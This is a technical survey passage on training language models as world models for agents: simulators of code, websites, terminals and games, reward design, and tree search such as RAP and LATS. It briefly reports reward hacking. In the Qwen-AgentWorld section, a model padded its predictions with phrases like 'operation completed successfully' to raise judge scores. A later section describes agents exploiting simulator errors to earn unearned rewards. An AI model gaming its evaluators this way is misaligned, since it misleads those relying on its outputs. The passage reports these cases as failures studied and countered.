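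Programs are a convenient source of transitions because a computer can run them and record every step. In *CWM*, Meta's FAIR CodeGen team (2025) trained the 32-billion-parameter Code World Model on traces of more than 120 million Python functions. The action is a line of code, and the next state is the contents of the local variables after it runs. If `total` is 5 and `n` is 2, the line `total = total + n` leads to a state in which `total` is 7. The target state leaves out unchanged values, so the trace shows an ellipsis for `n`.

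The team also used 3 million runs in which agents tried to fix bugs or add missing features in real code repositories. It kept the failed attempts so the model would learn how the environment responds and not only how to succeed. The finished model correctly predicts the output of 94.3% of the short programs in the CruxEval benchmark. It resolves 65.8% of the software problems in SWE-bench Verified when it can generate several solutions and submit the best one. These scores reflect all of its training, including reinforcement learning on coding and mathematics, so they do not show how much the traces contributed.

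Websites are harder to record on this scale. For WebWorld, Xiao and colleagues collected about 294,000 runs by having crawlers click on random elements of public websites for 3 to 10 steps. Language-model agents added 38,000 runs of free exploration and 94,000 successful runs on specific tasks. The advertised total of 1.06 million trajectories also includes about 548,000 chats, question-and-answer pairs and text descriptions, which are not recorded browsing.

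The largest WebWorld model, with 32 billion parameters, scored 71.0% for factual accuracy on the researchers' own benchmark, as judged by GPT-4o. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 71.3%, and a model of the same size without WebWorld's training scored 40.1%. But WebWorld tends to predict that the agent's actions will work. This may be partly because Xiao and colleagues removed steps in which nothing visibly changed and, for the tasks, kept only successful runs. Removing unchanged steps filters out pages that failed to load, but it also filters out clicks that really do nothing. Dreamer 4's designers limited the share of successful attempts in their data to avoid similarly optimistic predictions.

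### Exact match as a reward

Supervised learning scores one token at a time, always with the correct preceding tokens in place. It never scores a complete prediction that the model has written itself. Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *RLVR-World*, add a stage of reinforcement learning that does. For each state and action, the model writes a group of candidate predictions, and a program gives each a reward. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 if the predicted state, score and game status all match the recording exactly, and 0 otherwise. Training makes a candidate more or less likely according to its advantage:

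advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight candidates are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct candidate has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all get the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the group. This method therefore needs a model that is already right some of the time.

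Wu and colleagues started with a 1.5-billion-parameter model that predicted almost no state changes correctly. They fine-tuned it on answers from a much larger model, DeepSeek-R1, then applied reinforcement learning. The table shows exact-match accuracy on the 31 text games that Wang, Todd and colleagues used to test GPT-4.

| Model | State unchanged | State changed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B model before training | 12.0% | 0.1% | 7.1% |
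| After supervised learning | 38.9% | 24.2% | 32.9% |
| After reinforcement learning, exact-match reward | 73.6% | 33.1% | 57.0% |
| After reinforcement learning, reward tailored to the task | 83.7% | 33.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 73.9% | 51.6% | 64.8% |

The small model nearly matches GPT-4 overall, but mostly because it learned to recognize when the state stays the same. The figures imply that this happens in about 59% of the test cases. A program that copied the current state would be right about 59% of the time, provided the game's score and status also stayed the same in those cases. On transitions that change the state, the small model is 18 points behind GPT-4, which did even better (59.9%) in another setting that Wang and colleagues tried.

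For web pages, Wu and colleagues trained the model to predict only the changed items in the accessibility tree. They used the F1 score as the reward because an all-or-nothing reward would be too strict for a page with many changes. F1 combines the share of predicted changes that are correct with the share of actual changes that the model predicted. If a click makes three changes and the model predicts four, two of them correctly, these shares are 1/2 and 2/3 and the F1 score is 0.57. Reinforcement learning raised the average F1 score from 49.9% to 65.1%, but a web agent that used the predictions to choose its actions improved only slightly, completing 14.3% of tasks instead of 12.1%.

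### Rewards for meaning and for the agent's next decision

Exact-match scoring gives no credit for a correct prediction in different words. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) describes a model that learned to predict what the next state means instead of how the environment words it. In ALFWorld, its predictions omit the numbers in object names such as "egg 1". In simulated conversations with customers, the model considers several possible customer replies before it writes one. Predicting meaning frees the model from arbitrary phrasing, but it also omits some details that a planner needs, such as the number an agent has to type in "take egg 1".

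A reward for similarity in meaning can favor a shop page that lacks the product the agent needs. *Beyond State Consistency* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested WebShop pages with either that product or irrelevant content removed. Pages missing the product scored 0.974 on BERTScore, a common measure of similarity in meaning, while pages missing irrelevant content scored only 0.859.

Huang and colleagues instead reward predictions that leave the agent's next decision unchanged. Their Behavior Consistency Reward (BehR) uses the action a* that an expert took next in the recorded run. A separate language model, the reference agent, computes how likely it would be to take that action after seeing the real state s, and how likely after seeing the predicted state ŝ. With h as the history, the reward is

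R = − | ℓ(a* | h, ŝ) − ℓ(a* | h, s) |

where ℓ is the average log-probability of the action's tokens. The reward is highest, at zero, when the two probabilities are equal. In training, Huang and colleagues use exp(R), which is the smaller average token probability divided by the larger. Suppose the next action is to click on a certain mug. If the average token probability is 0.8 with the real page and 0.05 with a predicted page that lacks the mug, exp(R) is 0.05/0.8, or about 0.06. A predicted page that makes the right choice too obvious also loses reward, which discourages the world model from making tasks easier than they are.

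The researchers applied this training to the WebShop and TextWorld models from *From Word to World*. In WebShop, exact-match accuracy rose only from 79.05% to 79.19%, but plans made in the model worked more often. They measured this with a stricter consistency ratio, which counts only tasks that the agent also completes when it acts directly. The ratio rose from 34% to 48% for an agent based on Qwen3-8B, from 76% to 84% for GPT-4o, and only from 73% to 74% for GPT-5. A version trained with an F1 reward for word overlap did worse than the original model with two of the four agents, so the gains did not come from reinforcement learning alone.

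These numbers are small in absolute terms. The Qwen3-8B agent completed only 29 of the 200 tasks in the real shop, so its improvement amounts to four tasks, and Huang and colleagues trained each version only once. The reward checks only one action per state, so a predicted page can get every other product wrong and still receive full reward if the expert's choice remains equally likely. That may be enough for an agent that behaves like the expert, but a search that tries other actions would depend on parts of the page that the reward doesn't check.

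### Qwen-AgentWorld

The most ambitious model of this kind so far comes from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Zuo, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to simulate seven kinds of environment: web search, Linux terminals, software repositories, Android phones, websites, desktop computers, and tools called through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside services. The model represents phone, web and desktop screens as text outlines, not images. It comes in two sizes, with 35 billion and 397 billion parameters.

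The training data contains more than 10 million trajectories. The team collected some by running environments for this purpose, and took others from public terminal recordings and logs or from runs collected while developing other Qwen models. A prompt describes the environment, the possible actions and often the initial state, such as which programs a computer has installed. It can also include instructions for the simulation, for example to act as a machine with only 2 GB of free disk space.

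The first of three training stages is next-token prediction on trajectories and on texts about fields such as law, medicine and finance. Many tool responses just repeat the request, so learning to predict them teaches the model little. A program measures how many words each request and response share, and training uses only 5% of the tokens from responses that are almost pure repetition. The remaining tokens stay in the history as context.

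The second stage teaches the model to reason before it predicts, using 7,094 examples. For each one, a general reasoning model wrote three attempts, and a judge kept the best unless it was still too poor.

The third stage is reinforcement learning on about 92,000 examples. Another language model scores each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factual accuracy, consistency, realism and quality, and these scores make up 90% of the reward. For some of the data, programs can check whether specific results are right, and these checks make up the other 10%.

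The model soon learned to raise its scores without making its predictions more accurate, by adding phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated". Zuo and colleagues responded by using the programs as an anchor and telling the judge to require exact matches wherever the result is fully determined. They also tried rewarding predictions that a judge could not tell apart from real output, but training barely improved. The judge had to pick one even when the prediction and the real output were identical, so its choice was often noise.

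### How AgentWorldBench scores predictions

The same team built a benchmark, AgentWorldBench, with 2,170 test cases. Each contains the history of a real run by one of five strong agents, the next action, and the observation the real environment returned. GPT-5.2 scores the predicted observation against the real one on the same five criteria. The final score is the average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

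The judge requires an exact match only for some details, such as the output of a calculation. A timestamp or process number only has to be in the right format and range, because no simulator could predict it. A plausible version number is enough for software that was already on the machine.

The table shows the average score and four of the seven domains.

| Model | Search | Terminal | Software engineering | Desktop | Average, all seven |
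|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 397B | 37.8 | 57.7 | 68.5 | 67.9 | 58.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.3 | 53.7 | 66.3 | 68.6 | 58.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.3 | 57.5 | 64.6 | 70.2 | 57.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 35.1 | 59.2 | 64.1 | 66.6 | 56.6 |
| Qwen-AgentWorld, 35B | 36.7 | 54.0 | 65.6 | 65.9 | 56.4 |
| Qwen3.5, 397B, without this training | 30.8 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 60.9 | 54.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30.2 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 66.9 | 54.6 |
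| Qwen3.5, 35B, without this training | 26.0 | 46.1 | 47.6 | 56.3 | 47.7 |

The larger Qwen-AgentWorld model has the highest average, but it leads GPT-5.4 by less than half a point. Its last training stage also rewarded it on the benchmark's criteria, an advantage that the other companies' models lack. To check that the result does not depend on one judge, Zuo and colleagues used three judges from different companies, which ranked the models in nearly the same order, with rank correlations of 0.92 to 0.99. This agreement supports the broad ranking but cannot confirm such a small lead, and all three judges applied the Qwen team's criteria.

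The gains over the untrained Qwen models are larger and easier to interpret, at 4.0 points for the large model and 8.7 for the small one. The small model, which has 35 billion parameters, comes close to the frontier models of mid-2026. Search remains the hardest domain for every model because its results depend on the current contents of the web.

The team also ran the reinforcement learning stage on terminal data alone. The terminal score rose by 14.2 points, but so did the scores for software engineering (by 11.5), search (11.8) and MCP tools (5.0). Zuo and colleagues conclude that the model acquired general knowledge of how environments respond. This is plausible for software engineering, which also involves running commands. It is less convincing for search, because terminal sessions contain little information about what a search engine will return. Some of the improvement in search may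 come from learning what kind of answer the judge prefers.

### Training agents in simulated environments

A better test of a simulator is whether practicing in it improves agents' performance in the real environment. Reinforcement learning needs thousands of attempts, and *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026) lists several reasons to avoid making them all in the real environment: websites and programs respond slowly and are hard to copy in large numbers, and an agent that is still learning may delete files or send messages by mistake.

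In simulated training, the world model returns the observations and often determines the reward. In *Scaling Automatic Research Agents via World Models* (2026), for example, a language model predicts the result of running an agent's code, and training uses the predicted score r̂ in place of the real score r. The agent therefore learns to maximize the expected value of r̂, and it gains as much from a solution that the model overrates as from one that is really better.

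Training on simulated runs can still improve agents. Xiao and colleagues used WebWorld to generate 8,000 runs and fine-tuned agents on them. On WebArena's website tasks, the success rate rose from 9.8% to 20.7% for an agent with 8 billion parameters and from 15.1% to 24.3% for one with 14 billion.

Zuo and colleagues tested their simulator on OpenClaw, an agent platform for everyday digital work that the simulator had not been trained on. Starting from a few real runs, they created 4,000 simulated environments and trained a 35-billion-parameter agent in them. The agent's score rose from 65.4 to 69.7 on one OpenClaw benchmark and from 47.9 to 55.0 on another. The quality of the simulator mattered, since training with an ordinary Qwen model as the simulator gave scores of 66.7 and 47.8.

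Results with MCP tools were less straightforward. The table shows success rates on two benchmarks that use real tools.

| Training | Tool Decathlon | MCPMark |
|---|---|---|
| None in simulation | 32.4% | 21.5% |
| Simulation without control instructions | 31.5% | 24.6% |
| Simulation with control instructions | 36.1% | 33.8% |

The control instructions come from successful runs in real environments. They specify when the simulator should return errors or incomplete results and what final state counts as success, while a summary in the prompt describes hidden facts such as the contents of a database. Training without the instructions brought little or no benefit, which Zuo and colleagues attribute to the simulator having too little information to respond faithfully. Simulation reduced the amount of real interaction but still relied on real runs for the instructions.

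For web search, they took the opposite approach and invented the facts. Each of 1,000 fictional worlds has a database of a few hundred consistent entries, such as a ranking of invented smartphones. Because the facts are fictional, the agent cannot answer from memory and the simulator cannot contradict real ones. After training in these worlds, the 35-billion-parameter agent's score on WideSearch, a benchmark of real web research, rose from 34.0% to 50.3%, compared with 45.6% after training with a live search engine.

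Much of the simulated search engine's advantage over the real one probably comes from giving the agent a harder exercise. The simulator had instructions to show only partial information in its search results, so the agent had to open the pages to find complete answers. During training, the number of pages it opened per task rose from about 2.5 to 4. With the live search engine, it fell to 1.5, because real search results often contain enough to answer simple questions. Researchers could create the same kind of exercise by shortening a real search engine's results, so the advantage does not mean that a simulated search engine is better.

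### Prediction as a warm-up for agents

Training a model to predict environments can also make it a better agent. Zuo and colleagues trained a 35-billion-parameter model using only the reinforcement learning stage, in which the model predicts single observations and never acts. They then tested it as an agent without further training. Its success rate rose from 33.3% to 39.6% on the terminal tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 and from 64.5% to 67.9% on SWE-bench Verified. Scores rose on all seven benchmarks, including three in domains that the prediction training did not cover.

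One task shows how this could work. The agent has to set up a mail server, but the server rejects messages to a mailing list. Before the training, the agent expected a new delivery route to be enough and ran out of time trying variations. After the training, it correctly predicted that the server would reject the unknown address before checking any route, so it first added the address to the list of valid recipients. Across Terminal-Bench tasks, the share of such explicit predictions that were correct rose from 69.9% to 78.3%.

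The comparison doesn't include an agent that received the same amount of reinforcement learning on another reasoning task, so some of the gains might have come from any such training. *EnvACE* (2026) links prediction and action more closely by having the agent rehearse the environment's responses during its own training, so the same process improves both.

### When the agent leaves the training data behind

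A simulator trained on fixed recordings can become less reliable as the agent improves. Suppose the recordings of a shop contain many keyword searches but no use of the price filter. When an agent in training tries the filter, the world model has to predict the resulting page without having seen an example. If it wrongly shows the cheap mug that the agent needs, the agent receives a reward and uses the filter more often. Training thus steers the agent toward actions that the recordings don't cover. The model also uses each page it generates to predict the next one, so the simulated shop drifts further from the real one.

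*Rollback* (2026) describes the same problem in robotics. Recordings of skilled operators contain few of the collisions that a clumsy policy causes. A model trained on these recordings may predict that a block stays upright when it should topple, and a search for good plans can then find this error and count it as a success.

One solution is to keep retraining the world model on recordings of what the current agent does. *WebSynthesis* (2025) describes WebEvolver, a system that improves a web agent and its world model together in this way. *CoMAP* (2026) likewise uses the agent's latest runs to build training targets for the world model, while the model's predictions help the agent revise its decisions. These systems correct the world model's errors in the states the agent actually visits, much as DreamerV3 does, but they need continued access to the real environment, which reduces the savings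 from simulation.

Other systems keep the language model's weights fixed and update the information given to it. In *CoEx* (Kim and Hwang, 2025), the agent adds what it learns from each subgoal to a stored description of the world, written partly in text and partly in code. Zhang and colleagues prefer stored transitions and rules for WorldEvolver because repeated retraining is expensive and can erase what a model learned earlier.

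WorldEvolver also withholds predictions that seem unreliable. It computes the geometric mean of the probabilities the model assigned to the prediction's tokens, and if this falls below a threshold, the agent chooses its action without seeing the prediction. The filter can remove low-probability predictions, but it misses wrong descriptions of a page that the model rated as highly probable. Those errors become visible only after the agent has acted and the real page has loaded.

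## Tree search over states a language model imagines

A tree search may query a world model hundreds of times before the agent acts, and most of those predictions start from states the model itself predicted. In Reasoning via Planning (RAP), a 2023 method by Hao and colleagues, a language model predicts all of these states.

RAP combines MCTS with a single language model whose weights stay fixed. The model proposes actions, assigns each one a probability, and predicts their results. It can also judge its own steps when asked whether they are correct, with a reward based on the probability of the answer "Yes".

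Hao and colleagues also used RAP on math problems, where the state is the list of values found so far, an action is asking a smaller question, and the next state adds the answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, RAP with ten iterations solved 48.6%, compared with 46.8% for a majority vote among ten ordinary answers. But answering a smaller question is a reasoning step that no environment responds to. Blocksworld, a standard planning puzzle, is a better test of a world model because its actions have definite effects.

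### One iteration in Blocksworld

In Blocksworld, a hand rearranges colored blocks into stacks, holding one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another block, or stack a block on another block. It can only take a block that is clear, meaning nothing is on top of it.

Suppose a red block is on a blue one, and a yellow block is next to them on the table. The goal is to have red on yellow and blue on red. The first action can be either "pick up yellow" or "unstack red from blue". In its first iteration, the search predicted the result of both, followed "pick up yellow", and reached its depth limit without meeting either goal condition. The second iteration runs as follows.

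*Selection* starts at the root. "Pick up yellow" now has a low value, so the search takes "unstack red from blue" instead. The model has already predicted the resulting state, in which the hand is holding red, and blue and yellow are clear on the table. The search has not explored beyond this state.

In the *expansion* phase, the language model predicts the state that would follow each of the three valid actions from there. These predictions are the first three rows of the table. The other four rows come from the *simulation* phase, in which the search repeatedly takes the action with the best immediate reward. For simplicity, the only reward in this example is the number of goal conditions met.

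| Current state | Action | Predicted next state | Goal conditions met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand holds red | put down red | All three blocks are on the table; the hand is empty | 0 |
| Hand holds red | stack red on blue | Red is on blue; blue and yellow are on the table; the hand is empty | 0 |
| Hand holds red | stack red on yellow | Red is on yellow; yellow and blue are on the table; the hand is empty | 1 |
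| Red is on yellow | unstack red from yellow | The hand holds red; yellow and blue are on the table | 0 |
| Red is on yellow | pick up blue | Red is on yellow; yellow is on the table; the hand holds blue | 1 |
| Hand holds blue | put down blue | Red is on yellow; yellow and blue are on the table; the hand is empty | 1 |
| Hand holds blue | stack blue on red | Blue is on red; red is on yellow; yellow is on the table; the hand is empty | 2 |

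The state in the last row meets the whole goal, so RAP gives it a very large reward, say 100. *Back-propagation* then adds up the rewards that follow each action on the path. The four rewards are 0, 1, 1 and 100, so "unstack red from blue" gets a value of 102, compared with 0 for "pick up yellow". The search has found a four-action plan, and this iteration took seven state predictions.

To make one prediction, the language model reads the rules and two worked examples of the same kind of action. It then writes what changes, for instance that the hand now holds the blue block. The system adds the new conditions to the state and deletes those that are no longer true.

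A single omission from a predicted state can prevent the search from finding a good plan. RAP works out the valid actions from the predicted state, so if the model's prediction omitted that the blue block is clear once the red one is removed, "pick up blue" would not be among them. The search could then never find the plan in the table, however many iterations it ran.

### Success rates and outside help

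Hao and colleagues tested RAP with LLaMA-33B, an open model from 2023, on 201 problems with up to five blocks. They compared RAP with having LLaMA-33B and GPT-4 write out plans directly. The last column weights each group by its number of problems.

| Method | 2 steps (30 problems) | 4 steps (57) | 6 steps (114) | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B, direct plan | 17% | 2% | 0% | 3% |
| GPT-4, direct plan | 50% | 63% | 40% | 48% |
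| RAP, 10 iterations | 100% | 86% | 26% | 54% |
| RAP, 20 iterations | 100% | 88% | 42% | 64% |

Hao and colleagues report a "33% relative improvement" for RAP over GPT-4, based on average success rates of 64% and 48%. Nearly all of the lead comes from the shorter problems, since the difference on six-step problems is only about two problems out of 114. Doubling the iterations raised six-step success from 26% to 42%, so many of the earlier failures came from too little search rather than wrong predictions.

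RAP also had help that GPT-4 did not. The system generated the list of valid actions from the puzzle's rules, so the search could choose an illegal move only if the predicted state was already wrong. It also compared each predicted state with the goal. Both are easy in Blocksworld, but nobody has a complete list of useful actions for a website or a formula for how close a page is to the goal.

In an ablation, RAP succeeded 46% of the time with action probabilities alone as the reward, and 88% when the reward also included the comparison with the goal. It succeeded 21% of the time with the goal comparison alone, 14% with only the model's judgment of its own steps, and 2% with no reward. Imagining states was therefore of little use without a good way to score them. None of these tests replaced the language model's predictions with the puzzle's true rules, so they do not show how many failures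 came from errors in the world model.

Even the goal check can favor the wrong action. Suppose red is on blue at the start, yellow is on the table, and the goal is to have red on blue and blue on yellow. One of the two conditions already holds. The shortest plan takes six actions and begins by taking red off blue, which lowers the number of conditions met from one to zero. Picking up yellow keeps that number at one but makes no progress toward the goal. The action probabilities can offset this, although Hao and colleagues note that they are less reliable when the goal is many steps away.

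On a larger set of problems with up to 12 steps, RAP with Llama-2 70B and ten iterations solved 65%, while direct plans solved 8%. RAP's success rate fell from 100% on two-step problems to 32% on twelve-step ones. This was an easier setting, in which the examples in the prompt had the same plan length as the problem. With examples of random lengths, RAP solved 51% of all problems and 9% of twelve-step ones. Longer problems require more correct predictions in a row and have far more possible plans to search in the same ten iterations, and the results do not show how much each of these contributes to the drop.

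### Blocksworld without search

Later models can solve such puzzles without a separate search. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) tested language models on 360 new tasks based on the most recent International Planning Competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, compared with 234 for the best conventional planning program, and GPT-5 did about as well as the conventional planners. GPT-3.5, from 2022, solved none. These totals are not for Blocksworld alone, but the tasks are much harder than five-block puzzles. When Corrêa replaced all the meaningful names in the descriptions, performance dropped, though Gemini 3.1 Pro remained competitive. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) instead studies how close reasoning models come to the shortest plan in Blocksworld.

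Small models can also learn the puzzle. In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026), versions of a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model that were trained on example plans and output only actions solved 99.2% of 166 new problems with three to five blocks. Versions that also wrote out the state between actions did slightly worse, averaging 97% after adjustments to their training data.

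The improvement does not extend to every recent test. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) gives results for four older open models without such training, on 40 Blocksworld problems each. Two solved 40%, Qwen2.5-72B solved 30%, and Mistral-7B solved none. All four failed every problem in Logistics, a puzzle about delivering packages by truck and plane.

RAP's large gains thus came from models that could barely plan on their own. A reasoning model can consider several moves and keep track of the blocks in its own text before it answers, so an outside search adds less on a puzzle of this size.

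### Search that acts in the real environment

Some of the best-known results for tree search with language models involve no imagined states. *Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents LATS, which also uses MCTS. At each expansion, LATS samples several actions, carries out each one in the environment, and stores the resulting observation. The language model scores the new states and, after a failed attempt, writes a note about what went wrong for later attempts to use. LATS, in the paper's words, "does not require a world model" because the environment supplies every transition.

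"Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models" argues that a language model can easily return to an earlier point if it is given the text up to that point. This resets the model but not the environment. If an agent has placed an order, deleting the order from its prompt does not cancel it. The approach works in the paper's tests because looking up a Wikipedia page changes nothing and the simulated shop WebShop can be restarted. The paper lists the ability to revert as an assumption that may not hold elsewhere.

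On 50 WebShop tasks, LATS with GPT-3.5 bought a fully correct product 38% of the time, compared with 32% for the best of 30 separate attempts, a difference of three tasks. On 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require information from several Wikipedia pages, LATS answered 63% correctly, compared with 38% for the best of 50 separate attempts. On HotPotQA, the agent received feedback on whether each answer was right. The other methods had the same feedback, so the comparison is fair, but an agent answering a new question would not have that feedback.

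Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024) took the same approach in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, using working copies of real websites, including a shop, a forum and a classifieds site. Their agent proposes up to five actions on a page, tries them, and explores next from the page that looks most promising. To go back, it resets the site and repeats every action that led to the earlier page, because the browser's back button can lose the scroll position and any text the agent had typed. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 18.9% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, where tasks involve images, and from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena.

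Li and colleagues include LATS in their map of text world models, although it doesn't meet their definition of one as a model that predicts the next state. The results from LATS and the website agent show that language-model agents benefit from search when every transition is correct. They don't show whether a language model could have generated the pages itself. A search over imagined pages would face the same difficulties, and some of those pages would also be wrong.

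Searching over imagined states is attractive partly because actions on a live site are hard to undo, as *WebOperator* (2025) describes. Its agent tries to return to an earlier state in a parallel browser tab, which avoids replaying everything in the main window. Some actions cannot be undone at all. Koh and colleagues suggest either blocking those actions or training a world model so that the agent can try them in simulation first.

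### How accurate the evaluator must be

A search has to judge unfinished plans, and poor judgments can cancel out the benefit of searching. Chen, White and colleagues (2024) measured this effect in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, using database queries and short math programs that a language model wrote step by step. Adding a line to a program has a known result, so the model did not have to predict the next state, and failures could come only from proposing bad lines or misjudging them.

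They compared tree search with re-ranking, which generates five complete programs and picks the one with the highest score. They first used an artificial evaluator that started from the true score and reversed it with a chosen probability. Tree search did worse than re-ranking when the evaluator was right at most 80% of the time, and began to do better at around 90% accuracy.

Tree search needs a very accurate evaluator because errors compound with each step. If a plan has five steps and the evaluator picks the right branch 80% of the time at each, the search stays on the right path 0.8⁵, or 33%, of the time. With 90% accuracy, the figure is 59%. This rough calculation overstates the problem, since a real search can sometimes return to a branch it passed over. But Chen and colleagues saw searches commit to a wrong unfinished program with a high score and hardly explore anything else.

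The next table shows how often real evaluators gave a correct program a higher score than a wrong one. Spider and Bird are sets of database questions.

| Evaluator | Spider | Bird | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-13B | 58.2% | 49.4% | 62.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 67.0% | 64.3% | 72.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 76.5% | 76.2% | 93.8% |
| GPT-3.5 with the results of running the program | 90.0% | 89.2% | 76.5% |

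Guessing would give an accuracy of 50%. As an evaluator, GPT-3.5 reached about 90% on the database questions only after the researchers ran each program and showed the model the output. Even then, tree search answered 66.0% of the Spider questions correctly, compared with 67.0% for re-ranking. With a perfect evaluator, tree search reached 76.2% and re-ranking 71.0%. The 90% threshold applies to these tasks and this program writer, and newer models are probably better judges. But the large improvement from real output is a reason for caution about imagined search, where the evaluator sees only a predicted result. A wrong prediction can mislead an evaluator that would have judged the real result correctly.

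The website agent's success also depended on how accurately pages were evaluated. On 200 VisualWebArena tasks, it succeeded 24.5% of the time without search and 28.5% when GPT-4o judged each page once. Averaging 20 judgments per page raised this to 37.0%, and using the true reward raised it to 43.5%. The pages were real in every case, so better evaluation alone produced the improvement from 28.5% to 43.5%.

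### Branching in open text

A search has to find branches before it can evaluate them. A six-step Blocksworld problem can have up to about 5⁶, or 15,625, action sequences. On a website, the agent cannot list every possible action, because it can type any text into a box. RAP and the website agent both sample a few actions from the language model. This keeps the tree small, but the search cannot find a plan if the model never suggests the plan's first action.

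DeepSeek ran into this problem on a larger scale. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on its reasoning model, lists MCTS among the methods that failed during development. The team divided answers into smaller parts, searched over them with a value model, and planned to train both the language model and the value model on the solutions found. This is how AlphaZero improved at chess. But the number of continuations of a text grows far faster than the number of chess positions, so the team limited how far the search could extend each node. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that this limit could leave the search stuck on a mediocre solution. The team also had difficulty training a value model to judge small steps, and without one the cycle of improvement did not start. They still found that MCTS can improve answers when a good value model already exists.

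DeepSeek's search explored reasoning steps, so it didn't need a world model to predict what each step would produce. Adding a sentence to an answer always gives the old text plus that sentence. The search's failure is therefore evidence about branching and evaluation, and it doesn't test language models as world models. A planner that searches over imagined environments faces the same two difficulties and also has to predict transitions.

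*DeepSearch* (2025) describes a more successful use of MCTS in training, for problems whose final answers a program can check. Each step in its tree is 256 tokens long, so an answer of 16,384 tokens has at most 64 steps. The researchers tried lengths from 128 to 1,024 tokens. Longer steps made the tree narrower and correct solutions harder to find. A length of 256 gave the best balance between coverage and computation.

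### The cost of a modest tree

Consider a search with 20 iterations in which each iteration adds five new levels and each level has four candidate actions. One level takes one call to propose the actions, four to predict the next states and four to evaluate them. The total is

20 × 5 × (1 + 4 + 4) = 900 calls

At 900 calls per search, an agent that plans again after each of ten actions would need 9,000 calls, compared with 10 if it acted without searching. In each search, 400 of the calls predict states. These predictions total 40,000 tokens if each state takes 100 tokens to describe, or 800,000 if each state is a web page of 2,000 tokens. Designers can avoid some of this computation by combining calls or, as in RAP, by skipping the most compute-intensive evaluations during rollouts.

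Tree search also took a lot of time and computation in experiments. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 with program output took an average of 263 seconds per Bird question with tree search and 18 seconds with re-ranking, for nearly the same accuracy. The website agent explores up to 20 pages for each decision. On each page, it samples up to 20 outputs to propose the next action and up to 20 for the evaluation, for a total of up to 800 outputs per decision. Much of the benefit came from looking one step ahead. On the 200-task subset, success rose from 24.5% without search to 32.0% with one step and five candidate actions, and to 37.0% with five steps.

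One way to speed up the search is to stop generating states as text. *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (Shlomi, Levy and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only to turn descriptions of states and actions into lists of numbers. A small network predicts the numbers for the next state, and the system looks up the real state that matches them best. This takes about 0.17 milliseconds per transition once the states are stored. Including about 15 minutes of training, the method takes less total time than generating states with Llama-3.3-70B after roughly 4,300 transitions, or about 11 of the searches above. However, the system has to have seen the environment in training. It ranked the true next state among its top five of 128 candidates 99.7% of the time on problems it had trained on, 54.6% on new problems of a familiar kind, and 6.6% in a new environment, where guessing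 gives 3.9%.

### Errors along a branch

Shlomi and colleagues also tested how well language models predict transitions in two planning puzzles. In Logistics, GPT-5.4 always included the true next state among its candidate answers. In Ferry, where a boat carries one car at a time, it did so only 56% of the time. When the model instead had to choose the next state from a list of 128, it was right in 92% of Logistics cases and 44% of Ferry cases. Differences in wording therefore do not fully explain the Ferry errors, and a strong model can fail to track states even in a simple world. A deep search in Ferry would include many impossible states.

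Their own system shows how errors can build up and how a planner can limit them. With 1,000 candidate states in Logistics, the system identified the next state 75% of the time when each step began from the true current state. When it used its own raw predictions as input, accuracy fell to 40%. When it first replaced each prediction with the closest real state, accuracy was 69%. Each replacement removed small errors but did not correct a wrong choice of state. A language model has no list of real states to choose from, but a program could reject impossible predictions, such as a state in which a car is in two places.

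Another solution is to make fewer predictions, each covering more time. *Tree of Options* (ICLR 2026) searches over *options*, which are multi-step actions such as collecting wood in Minecraft. The language model suggests options and predicts the state after each one, and MCTS searches over these predicted states. The model then writes code that carries out the chosen options through basic game actions.

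Suppose a task takes 12 basic actions and the model predicts each result correctly 95% of the time. If errors are independent, all 12 predictions will be right 54% of the time. If the model instead predicts the results of three options of four actions each, with the same accuracy, all three predictions will be right 86% of the time. With five choices at each point, using options also reduces the number of possible plans from about 244 million to 125. *Joint Learning of Hierarchical Neural Options* (2026) makes a similar case for modeling the effects of whole skills in reinforcement learning, which lets an agent rule out many skills without trying them.

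This calculation assumes that predicting the result of an option is no harder than predicting the result of a basic action. That may be true of a language model, since people write "I collected some wood" far more often than they describe each swing of the axe. But the prediction also depends on whether the agent's code will work. If the agent gets stuck behind a tree, the model can predict the wrong next state even though it is right about what collecting wood usually does. *Tree of Options* reports substantial improvements over earlier language-model planners on long Minecraft tasks. In *Think Hierarchically, Act Optimally*, Kumar, Khatri and Karande also criticize searches over single basic actions, as well as planners that divide a task into subgoals but pursue each one without considering alternatives.

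### Board games

Deep search works well when predictions and evaluations are both reliable. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on text records of chess and three other games. Given a position and a move, the model outputs the new position, the legal moves and an estimate of the chance of winning after each move in a single call, so it serves as the transition function, the policy and the value function. Their version of MCTS for chess doesn't use a chess program to supply the rules. If the model outputs a position in an invalid format, the search gives that branch a value of minus infinity and avoids it.

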